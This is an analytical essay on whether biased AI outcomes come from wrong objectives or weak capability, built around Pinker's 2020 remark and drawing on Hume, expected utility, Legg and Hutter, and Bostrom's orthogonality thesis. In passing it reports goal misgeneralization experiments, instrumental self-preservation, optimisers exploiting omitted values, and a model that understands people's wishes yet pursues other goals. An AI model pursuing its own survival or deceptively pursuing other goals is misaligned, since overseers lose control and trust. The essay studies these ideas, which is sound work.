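# Whether biased AI outcomes come from a wrong objective or from insufficient capability

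## Pinker's claim about biased AI systems

Employers, banks, courts and hospitals use software that learns from past records to help them decide whom to interview, lend to, release or treat. Such software often works out worse for some groups than for others. A systematic difference of this kind is a biased outcome when people judge it unjust by some standard they can state. Engineers, philosophers and social scientists disagree about what causes biased outcomes. Some think the software is not good enough at its task and makes mistakes because it has learned from too little data or the wrong data. Others think that the software often does its task well but that people gave it the wrong task. The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the second view briefly in 2020. His version rests on a much older distinction between what one wants and how competently one gets it.

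### The exchange with Russell

Pinker made the remark in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, a podcast episode dated 15 June 2020 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The other guest was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Much of the conversation was about whether a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity, and bias took up only a few minutes.

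The subject came up when the host, Lucas Perry, asked about AI's near-term benefits and risks. Russell began with algorithms that pick up society's biases and then harm women and minorities. His example was Amazon's hiring tool, which he remembered as rejecting any résumé with the word "woman's" in it. According to *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the tool instead marked down résumés containing "women's". Russell called the problem serious but added that "technically that problem is manageable". He said researchers were learning to model an algorithm's social setting as well as the algorithm itself. Such a model can show in advance whether using the algorithm will create a harmful feedback loop, or whether its input data are open to selection bias.

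Pinker answered that a future technology should not be compared with an idealised present. Humans are "horribly biased", he said, and even simple formulas outdo their judgement, so a prediction algorithm has to be judged against humans. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, cite a 2002 study that supports him, in which automated loan underwriting was both more accurate and less racially disparate than human underwriting. They also caution that human decision makers often have aims besides accuracy. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, yet judges are reluctant to hold youth against them at sentencing. A comparison based only on accuracy would count that reluctance as an error, even though judges are reluctant because they consider young people less culpable.

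Pinker said that a system trained on an unrepresentative sample is "not a particularly intelligent system". But "if our goal is to overcome past inequities", he said, we do not want selections that copy the old proportions of women and minorities. If a system does copy them, he thought, it is because "we've given it the wrong goal", not because it lacks intelligence. He presented this as an application of his earlier point, made with a reference to David Hume, that what you want and how to get it are "logically independent questions". Nobody took up the claim, and Russell's reply addressed autonomous weapons, the other topic under discussion. The claim therefore remains an aside, with no worked example and no response to objections.

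### What it means to give a system a goal

Engineers use examples to train hiring systems of the kind Pinker and Russell were discussing, rather than giving them a goal in plain words. Nobody can write down all the rules people use to recognise a cat in a photograph, for instance, so engineers collect many photographs that people have already labelled, and a learning algorithm searches them for patterns that separate cats from everything else. The engineers hope the patterns will also hold for new photographs.

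Barocas and colleagues give a simplified hiring example. A firm has the college grades and interview scores of its past recruits, and it wants to know how good a new applicant would be. Nobody directly records how good an employee is, so the firm has to use something that is recorded, such as the average performance-review score after two years. That score is the target variable, and each past recruit's recorded score is a label. The algorithm fits a formula that predicts the review score from grades and interview scores, and the firm hires the applicants whose predicted scores are above a cutoff.

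The loss function determines what counts as a good fit by assigning a penalty to every possible mistake. The loss ℓ(*ŷ*, *y*) is the penalty when the system guesses *ŷ* and the target's true value is *y*. Training searches for the formula with the lowest average loss. The book's chapter on *Classification* gives the simplest case, a yes-or-no question where each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct answer has a loss of 0. The best rule then answers yes whenever the probability of yes, given the facts of the case, is above one half.

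The best decision rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *a* be the harm from a false alarm, *b* the harm from a miss, and *p* the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The expected harm is *a*(1 − *p*) for answering yes and *bp* for answering no, so yes is the better answer when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). A doctor who thinks a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability is above 10%, while one who thinks the two errors are equally bad should act when it is above 50%. The threshold differs because the objective differs, even though the system has the same information about the patient in both cases.

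So when Pinker says that "we" gave a system the wrong goal, he could mean several things:

- The *intended goal* is what the people responsible want the system to bring about. For the toy firm it might be a staff that does good work, chosen without regard to sex.
- The *stated objective* is the quantity that training in fact makes as small or as large as possible. For the firm it is the average squared gap between predicted and recorded review scores. Sex and fairness appear nowhere in it.
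- The *learned goal* is what the trained system's behaviour actually tends towards. If the best-reviewed recruits on file all happened to come from one university, a formula could fit the file very well by favouring that university, which nobody asked for.
- *Capability* is how well a system achieves a given objective across varied conditions. A formula that predicts review scores well for the head office and badly for every other branch has rather little of it.

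An AI system can remain capable while pursuing the wrong goal, as an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game by rewarding it for doing so. Under unfamiliar conditions, the agent could still get through the levels, but it no longer went after the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contains a stricter test, which counts a failure as a goal failure only if the system had the capabilities it needed for the intended goal. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. The researchers concede that it is "quite challenging" to define what a capability is in a neural network, and this difficulty would affect any attempt to apply the test to bias.

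### Two senses of "bias"

A statistician calls an estimate biased when its average differs from the true value. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Amazon's predicted delivery times, which would be biased in this sense if they were always a few hours too early, without necessarily being unfair to any group of customers. A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that in many American cities, White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an eligible neighbourhood. Amazon replied that it had chosen neighbourhoods based on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. If that is true and the cost estimates were correct on average, the system had no statistical bias, but its outcome could still be biased because of the history that segregated American cities by race.

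In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) attribute much of the confusion about bias to people using the word sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation. They define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical or moral. A system can meet one standard but miss the other. Engineers sometimes add a statistical bias on purpose to offset unfairness that arose elsewhere, a practice that *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) covers. Pinker's claim about goals depends on the difference between the two standards, since he has in mind a system that gets its statistics right and still does something unjust.

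### Bad samples and wrong goals

His remark about unrepresentative samples is the less controversial part. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) recounts a well-known case from the same month, in which a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned an easily recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the network had learned mostly from white faces, and that the same network trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. In Pinker's terms this is a capability failure, because the tool was meant to restore the face in the photograph and could not do so for a great many faces. LeCun and Pinker can agree about that case. They disagree if LeCun's claim is meant to cover every case, because it would then rule out bias in a system with sound data and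 a bad goal.

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of bias in data. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. For example, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be re-arrested before trial learns only from those whom judges released, because people in jail have no opportunity to be re-arrested. It has no data at all on kinds of defendant whom judges never release. Societal bias occurs when the data are representative and accurate but record something objectionable. Even if crime could be measured perfectly, they write, the figures would be free of statistical bias but would still reflect an unjust society, including its decisions about what to define as a crime.

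This is very close to Pinker's division, but Mitchell and colleagues also count measurement errors as statistical bias, such as loan records that omit the informal lending common in some immigrant communities. Pinker mentions only sampling, so it isn't clear how he would classify a system that predicts a badly measured target very well.

Pinker's remark about goals is conditional, which is lost when people quote only its last few words. If the aim is to overcome past inequities, nobody with that aim can want selections that copy the old proportions, because they leave those inequities in place. This is close to true by definition, as Pinker says. His conclusion about where the fault lies also depends on a factual premise, that the system is good at the objective it was given, so that copying the past counts as success by that objective. A crude system might produce the old proportions because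 it cannot tell applicants apart, and then his conclusion would be wrong even for people who share his aim.

Some employers want only the highest predicted review scores, or want to go on hiring as they always have. For them, a system that does this has the right goal. An outsider can object to what the employer wants, but no engineer made a mistake in passing it on. Barocas and colleagues warn against confusing the error of choosing a target that misses the decision maker's goal with the error of having a goal that others have good reason to reject. "We've given it the wrong goal" covers both, and the "we" makes it easy to overlook that the people who set the objective are usually not the people who suffer from it.

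Pinker also spoke of "selections", which involve a decision as well as a prediction. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that unfairness comes from the decision about how to use an estimate, not from the estimate alone. An accurate forecast of whom a firm would have hired under its old habits could help an auditor expose discrimination. But if the firm interviews whoever scores highest on that forecast, it continues the discrimination. The wrong goal may therefore be in the rule for using a model, even when nothing is wrong with the model itself.

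Stinson gives an example of this that involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet were left without them. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was complete and correct, so there was nothing in the data to fix.

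### What turns on the diagnosis

If the fault is insufficient capability, the fix is more data, more representative data or a better model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a planning system with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores those results. A better predictor would probably make the system more competent in new situations, but it wouldn't change the scores. If the scores are wrong, the system may reach the wrong result more reliably.

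The same goes for hiring. Mitchell and colleagues observe that models reproduce unfair patterns "to the extent that they are predictive". If Pinker is right about a given system, a firm that responds with more records of the same kind and a stronger model will reproduce its past decisions more faithfully. Barocas and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm has no general way to separate a pattern people want it to extract, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from a stereotype, such as girls liking pink. That distinction depends on a social judgement, which the training data do not contain unless somebody adds it.

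The two repairs are not always so separate. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) examined the common practice of writing a human's trade-off between false alarms and misses into the loss function, as in the pneumonia example. In both applications they studied, this served the human worse than training with a loss function that ignored the human's objective and then adjusting the predictions to that objective. A related complication appears in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with agents that set their own targets. Judging whether a target is within reach takes capability, so an agent that gets better at judging this has fewer failures of both kinds.

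Correcting a wrong objective requires someone to decide what should replace it, so Russell's phrase "technically manageable" covers less than it seems to. Engineers can minimise almost any loss they can write down, but Mitchell and colleagues think that societal bias "may not have technical solutions at all", and they note that more data does not resolve a conflict between goals. A college that admits students by predicted grades will favour applicants headed for easy courses. If it also cares about need, leadership and contribution to campus life, it can add those to the target, but someone has to choose the weights. A bank may want profit where a social planner wants justice, and a better forecast of who repays will not settle which goal the lending system should pursue.

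## The argument that goals and intelligence are separate

Pinker credited Hume with separating goals from competence, and Russell, in the same conversation, traced the idea back to Aristotle. Philosophers and economists have stated it in quite different ways, and some versions support Pinker more than others do.

### Means and ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate about means rather than ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each takes the end for granted and works backwards, asking what would achieve it and what would achieve that in turn, until he reaches something he can do now. If there are several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. If a step proves impossible, for example because he needs money he cannot get, he gives up. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell recognised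 this passage as a description of a "backward regression goal planner", a type of program that AI researchers would write more than two thousand years later.

Scholars disagree about how literally to take Aristotle's claim that people deliberate about means and not ends. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends* (Cammack 2013) reports that most recent interpreters do not take it literally. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", and on their reading it covers working out what the end consists of. They add that a doctor may not ask whether to heal, but did once ask whether to become a doctor. Cammack thinks Aristotle meant what he wrote but used "deliberation" narrowly, for practical choices within a person's own power. In Cammack's view, ends come from nature, which for human beings includes language and politics, and people can still reason about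 ends because they grasp them with a different part of the intellect.

Aristotle only partly supports Pinker. He recognises that a capable agent can have a bad goal, since a clever bad man will reach by calculation what he sets before himself. But Aristotle doesn't call this excellence in deliberation, because the man ends up with "a great evil". He reserves that term for deliberation that tends to attain what is good.

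In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that neither abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, nor reasoning about causes moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Reasoning about causes shows people how to get or avoid things that already please or pain them, and someone who is indifferent to both a cause and its effect will not act on learning that they are connected. Hume concluded that reason, which he called "the slave of the passions", cannot oppose a desire, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason produces none.

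Hume also argued that a desire cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it does not represent anything. He compared it to being thirsty or over five feet tall, which don't represent anything either. In his view, a man who would let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch is not reasoning badly.

Hume allowed that people can loosely call a desire unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, and when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Someone may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stop when he learns that it is not. Suppose a firm trains its hiring system on review scores because it wrongly believes the scores track good work. The firm has given the system the wrong objective, but by Hume's test the mistake is a false belief about causes and effects, and there may be nothing wrong with what the firm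 ultimately wants. A wrong stated objective can therefore come from a failure of understanding, though the failure is the firm's and not the system's.

He also argued that people think reason sets goals because calm desires, such as benevolence or kindness to children, produce so little feeling that people mistake them for conclusions of reason.

### Preferences taken as given

Hume's division has a mathematical counterpart in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They considered choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed that a person can rank any two lotteries and that her rankings are consistent. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a coin toss between A and some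 other prize to a coin toss between B and the same prize. They also assumed that her preferences don't jump when a probability changes by a tiny amount.

They proved that, for anyone who meets these conditions, each outcome has a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average utility. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* notes that this is formally the same hypothesis as Bernoulli's much older one, with a somewhat different interpretation. The interpretation differs because, as EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, one must make assumptions about preferences before constructing a utility function. Utility in this sense records what somebody prefers, so it gives no grounds for criticising those preferences.

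Russell made the same observation on the podcast. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never discuss how an agent could rationally acquire its preferences, and they require only that the preferences be consistent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started with less money. But an employer who always prefers men to women can satisfy all their conditions, as can one who always prefers a balanced staff. Pinker added that people often misread the theory as recommending selfishness, when a utility function could include other people's happiness.

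Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, put the point more bluntly in *Reason in Human Affairs*. In a passage that Smus quotes, he wrote that reason is "wholly instrumental", meaning that at best it can help us reach a goal but cannot choose the goal for us. His article *Human Nature in Politics* shows how this matters in practice. It compares two theories of rationality used in political science and concludes that their predictions come mainly from added assumptions, such as what the actors want, rather than from the principle that people act rationally. Similarly, to predict whom a hiring system will select, we need to know what it is selecting for, not only that it is very good at its job.

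In a conversation about whether intelligence implies any particular goals, Pinker thought that it does not, "at least not by definition", and that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. This means that no answer to one settles the other, though the answers may still be correlated in practice, as height and weight are. Pinker himself thought it takes little to get from reasoning to a kind of impartiality once people care about persuading one another, though wanting to persuade is already a goal.

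### Beliefs and utilities in one formula

Decision theorists usually write the separation like this. An agent is choosing among acts, and each act *a* could lead to various outcomes *s*. The expected utility of an act is

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*), summed over all the outcomes *s*.

In expected utility theory, an agent chooses the act *a* with the highest sum of *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*) over all outcomes *s*, where *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to *s* if it does *a*, and *U*(*s*) is how much it values *s*. Its beliefs enter only through *P* and its values only through *U*, so either can change without the other.

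Suppose a selector, human or software, has one job to fill. It estimates that candidate X has a 0.70 probability of success and candidate Y has 0.66. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, so X's expected utility is 0.70 and Y's is 0.66, and it picks X.

Now suppose that Y belongs to a group the firm has long turned away, and that the people responsible want to correct the imbalance. They add 0.10 to the value of hiring Y, whether or not Y succeeds, which means they would accept a chance of success up to ten percentage points lower to correct the imbalance. Y's total is now 0.76, so the selector picks Y, although it has no new information about either candidate. Any addition above 0.04 would have had the same effect. No amount of data about job performance would be enough to determine whether the right addition is 0.10, 0.02 or nothing.

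Suppose instead that the selector values only success but has underrated Y, whose true probability of success is 0.74. It still picks X, and this time the choice is a mistake even for an employer who doesn't care about the imbalance, because X is four percentage points less likely to succeed. The error is in the selector's beliefs, so better data could correct it, and the selector would then pick Y with its goal unchanged.

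| Estimate for Y | Added value for correcting the imbalance | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | none | 0.70 | 0.66 | X |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.76 | Y |
| 0.74 | none | 0.70 | 0.74 | Y |
| 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.84 | Y |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | X |

As the last row shows, a selector whose goal accounts for the imbalance but that badly underrates Y picks X, just as a selector whose goal ignores the imbalance does. A rejected candidate who sees only the outcome can't tell which kind of selector rejected her, and researchers have proved a general theorem about this difficulty. The added value can also hide a bad estimate. If Y's true probability is 0.74, a selector that estimates 0.66 and adds 0.10 still makes the right choice despite its error.

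Psychologists draw a similar line within rationality. Pinker's later book on rationality defines it as "the ability to use knowledge to attain goals". A review of the book, *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, divides that ability into epistemic rationality, which is how well a person's beliefs fit the world, and instrumental rationality, which is how well she acts to get what she wants given her resources. Underrating Y is an epistemic failure. A selector with perfect estimates might stop reading after the first fifty applications and miss the best person, which would be an instrumental failure. Both are failures of capability that can occur even when the goal is right.

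### A definition of intelligence that leaves the goal open

In the two-candidate example somebody has to supply the utilities before the question of competence comes up. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a whole definition of intelligence on that arrangement. They collected definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

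Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set *E*.

Υ(π), the universal intelligence of an agent, is a single number. The other terms are as follows.

- π is the agent. Formally it is just a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what is inside it, so it could be a program or a person pushing buttons.
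- μ is an environment. It takes the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total, which spares them from having to choose how heavily to discount later rewards.
- *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
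- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)). An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter sum over so many environments because they wanted to reward flexibility. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, gets a very low score because it could only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores well above it.

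The terms that describe the agent don't include a goal. Legg and Hutter considered building one into the agent but rejected this because it would limit each agent to one goal. They couldn't explain the goal in words either, because that would assume the agent understands language. So they used the method of animal trainers and let the environment send a reward signal that indicates how well things are going. In a narrow sense every agent in the framework has the same fixed goal, to collect reward, but what it must do to collect it depends entirely on the environment.

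Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which somebody tosses two coins each round and the player guesses whether there will be no heads, one or two. A correct guess wins the coins, which are worth a dollar together. With fair coins the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the payment is reversed, so that the player wins a dollar for being wrong, the coins behave the same way but the best guess is now none or two, which is wrong three times out of four. Legg and Hutter treat the reversed game as another environment, and an intelligent agent would learn to do well in both. Likewise, one environment might reward an agent for copying a firm's past hires and another for offsetting them, and success in either would raise the agent's intelligence score.

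Legg and Hutter's definition comes close to supporting Pinker's separation of goals from intelligence. Under it, a system that faithfully reproduces an unjust pattern is no less intelligent for doing so if that earns the reward. But the definition is not entirely neutral about goals. The rule for handing out rewards is part of the environment's description, so a goal that takes a long program to describe counts for less than a simple one, whatever its merit. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls their work conscientious but rejects that appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also concede that *K* can be approximated but not computed exactly. Both problems concern how to add up performance across environments. Different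 weights would change the scores, but the rewards would still be set outside the agent.

They point out that an agent can make the most intelligent choice and still do badly. They imagine a man who offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one per round, and hands over each note if the player says "yes", but who will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who has not spotted the pattern may survive by luck. Likewise, one bad hire is poor evidence about a selector's ability. They also warn that when a tester uses rewards to convey the task, as with animals, the test mixes up solving the task with working out what it is. A low score may mean that the agent was poor at the task or that it never discovered what the task was.

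### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." In other words, he writes, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means. In geometry, "orthogonal" means at right angles, so a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

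Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, because the agent can rank plans by how well they would achieve that goal. So an agent with nearly any combination of intelligence level and final goal is logically possible. He gives deliberately odd examples, such as an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

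Bostrom thinks people resist the idea that goals and intelligence are separate because all the intelligent beings they have met are human. Compared with the range of possible minds, human minds are very similar, even those of two people as unlike as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, adds that if intelligence is only sophisticated means-end reasoning, nothing guarantees that wisdom and benevolence come with it, though we like to think they do.

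One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire moral beliefs, which would then move it to act morally. This objection fails if Hume is right that beliefs alone never motivate action, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or it could be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system that has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires but still pursues a goal effectively.

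Bostrom also deliberately writes "intelligence" and not "rationality". Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and his point is that the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on defining intelligence as skill at finding ways to achieve goals. Under that definition, it is hard to see how having more intelligence could exclude a goal, and critics who think that choosing good goals is part of intelligence have to start by rejecting the definition.

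The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, because the goal takes up memory and the system must also be able to connect it to its decisions. For example, a hiring filter that only counts keywords in résumés cannot have the goal of overcoming past inequities, whatever its owners want, because it has no way to represent inequity. Another exception is an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, which will probably not stay intelligent for long.

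### Possible agents and actual systems

Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He states in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent any goal one likes would be easy in practice. He also considers some goals more likely than others. He thinks an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values, and he expects designers' intentions to help somewhat in predicting what their systems pursue, provided the designers are competent enough to engineer the goals they intend.

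The thesis also covers only final goals. An agent's intelligence strongly affects what it pursues as a means to those goals, because a more capable agent notices more of what would help. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as their own survival, since an agent can seldom achieve its goals if it no longer exists. So even in theory, greater intelligence changes much of what an agent tries to do.

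Evidence from people supports only a loose independence between goals and intelligence. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* gives examples of highly intelligent people whose intelligence did not much affect their ethics, and concludes that the two seem to vary independently "to some extent". The two could still be fairly correlated, in people or in machines.

In trained systems, goals and capability are probably connected because the same training produces both. The expected-utility formula represents beliefs and values separately, but a hiring model trained on past decisions usually does not separate them and gives each application a single score. Women may score low because the records contain few women and the model predicts their performance badly, or because managers marked women down and the model predicts the managers' decisions well. Adding ten more years of records changes both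 the model's information and the pattern it learns to treat as success.

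## Whether choosing good goals is part of intelligence

Pinker did not always keep goals and intelligence apart. After his remark about bias, the 2020 conversation turned to whether superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo people at nearly every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Some of what he said about this relies on Hume's separation, but some seems to contradict it. The contradiction matters for his claim about bias because a critic could use the same reasoning to call a biased hiring system unintelligent.

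### The dispute with Russell over superintelligence

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker first addressed the fear that a very intelligent machine would want to dominate people. He thought this fear came from generalizing from a single species. Humans are both clever and domineering because natural selection made our ancestors compete for resources and mates, but a machine designed for another purpose has no such history. He called the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to Hume's distinction.

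Others fear a machine that does harm as a side effect. In one of Russell's examples, an AI whose goal is to cure cancer gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. Pinker replied that engineers don't design even simple machines for a single goal. A car has to get from A to B quickly, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He agreed that a super-optimizer with one goal would be a menace, but thought it would also be "self-evidently unintelligent". He had already written in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out from context what a speaker means.

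It is hard to hold all of these views at once. If goals and intelligence are independent, a machine could have eliminating cancer as its only goal and be brilliant at it. If having too few goals makes a system unintelligent, then a hiring system that optimizes only predicted review scores is unintelligent too, a diagnosis Pinker had rejected earlier in the conversation.

Russell thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a system always behaves as we would wish. He said such a system would pose no danger, but that nobody has explained how to build one. Engineers know how to build an optimiser, a machine that achieves the objective they write down as well as it can. Russell's own textbook taught this method for three editions, but he now considers it a broken way to design AI.

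He also called the number of goals a red herring, because any set of goals that can settle a choice amounts to one ranking of possible futures. Suppose a firm wants employees who get high review scores and stay for a long time, and it values an extra year of service at 0.2 review points. It has two goals, but its system still ranks applicants in a single list. A machine with a thousand goals would also produce a single ranking, by adding up more terms.

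For Russell, the danger comes from whatever the sum leaves out. Nobody who lists human values thinks to include the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser tends to push omitted quantities to extremes because doing so doesn't lower its score. Suppose that the firm's employees with short commutes stay slightly longer, and that the neighbourhoods near the office are mostly white. Between two applicants with otherwise equal predicted scores, the system will pick the nearer one every time, even if her predicted stay is only a week longer. The firm could add several more goals without changing this, unless one of them concerned who gets left out.

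Pinker answered that engineers test a system before they give it control over anything. Russell was doubtful, because Intel had tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee a machine's failures, it is also too complicated for the machine to become superintelligent in the way the scenarios require. Neither man thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Pinker's forecast may well be right, but it doesn't support his description of the single-minded optimiser as unintelligent. Russell has the stronger argument on that point, and it relies on the separation of intelligence from goals that Pinker himself had defended.

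### Understanding an instruction and having a goal

Pinker can remove most of the inconsistency by separating a system's final goals from its understanding of what people tell it. Anyone who says "cure cancer" takes for granted many limits on how to do it. If a machine's final goal is to do what the speaker wants and it gives people tumours, it has misunderstood the request, which is a failure of capability. But a machine whose final goal is simply fewer cancers may understand the speaker perfectly and still do this.

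The passage in *Enlightenment Now* mostly fits this reading. It takes intelligence to interpret a speaker, and to find the action that best satisfies several goals once somebody has said how much each one matters. Hume's separation leaves open how to decide how much each one matters. Pinker's examples persuade because he assumes that an intelligent machine would be trying to do what its designers meant, which is an assumption about its final goal.

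On this reading, his remark about bias still holds. A system trained on a firm's old hiring records receives no instruction, so if it copies the old proportions because copying them scores well, it has not misunderstood anyone. The diagnosis would be less obvious for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, since it might fail to grasp what "hire fairly" was supposed to rule out.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that human intelligence is closely integrated, so that problem-solving can't be separated from the emotions, desires and common sense that shape our goals. If she is right, a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to see that nobody wanted the tumours. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) claims to have evidence for something like this. It found that modern language models' answers mostly match human judgement rather than the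 behaviour of machines in science fiction, and concluded that general ability "naturally yields common sense", which would count against the orthogonality thesis.

Decent answers from language models don't establish that choosing good goals is part of intelligence. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that developers train commercial language models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings reward some behaviour over other behaviour. A decent answer may therefore come from the model's general ability, the goals that people rewarded, or both. The answers also show that a model can identify what people would want, but it could still pursue something else, as a confidence trickster does with his victims.

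### Whether reason can reject a goal

Hume's opponents hold that people can use reason to judge ends as well as means. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues for this in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), starting from the rule, which Hume's followers accept, that people ought to take the means to their ends. If a person's end is just whatever she turns out to pursue, she can never fail to pursue it, and a rule that nobody can break gives no guidance. For the rule to bind her, she must be committed to the end even when something else tempts her. Korsgaard thinks this commitment requires her to regard the end as worth pursuing, and then she needs reasons for having it.

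Defining a machine's goal as whatever it does creates a similar problem, because we could then never find the machine incompetent. Engineers avoid this by writing the objective down separately, so they can measure how far the system falls short of it without assuming that the system considers anything worthwhile. Korsgaard's argument is about agents who commit themselves to ends, so it applies to an employer who chooses a formula for ranking applicants but not to the formula itself. On her view, the employer owes a reason for his end.

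Parfit's man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays also poses a problem for Hume, because the distinction he makes has nothing to do with what makes pain bad. An employer who values good work except when a woman does it makes a similar distinction. If Parfit is right, that employer is irrational, and one could fairly call his hiring policy a failure of reason. But someone could still build an excellent system for carrying out that policy. Parfit's argument shows at most that "rational" means more than "good at achieving goals".

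Moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, have a fuller version of the objection that a highly intelligent agent would acquire moral beliefs and act on them. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* claims that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, so if some moral beliefs are true, they will tend to have those too. It adds that someone who believes an act is wrong has a very good reason to avoid it.

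*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies to two critics of the standard argument that AI endangers humanity. Häggström argues that intelligence would ensure good goals only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but admits that, if it held, most of his own case that a machine would keep a bad goal would fail.

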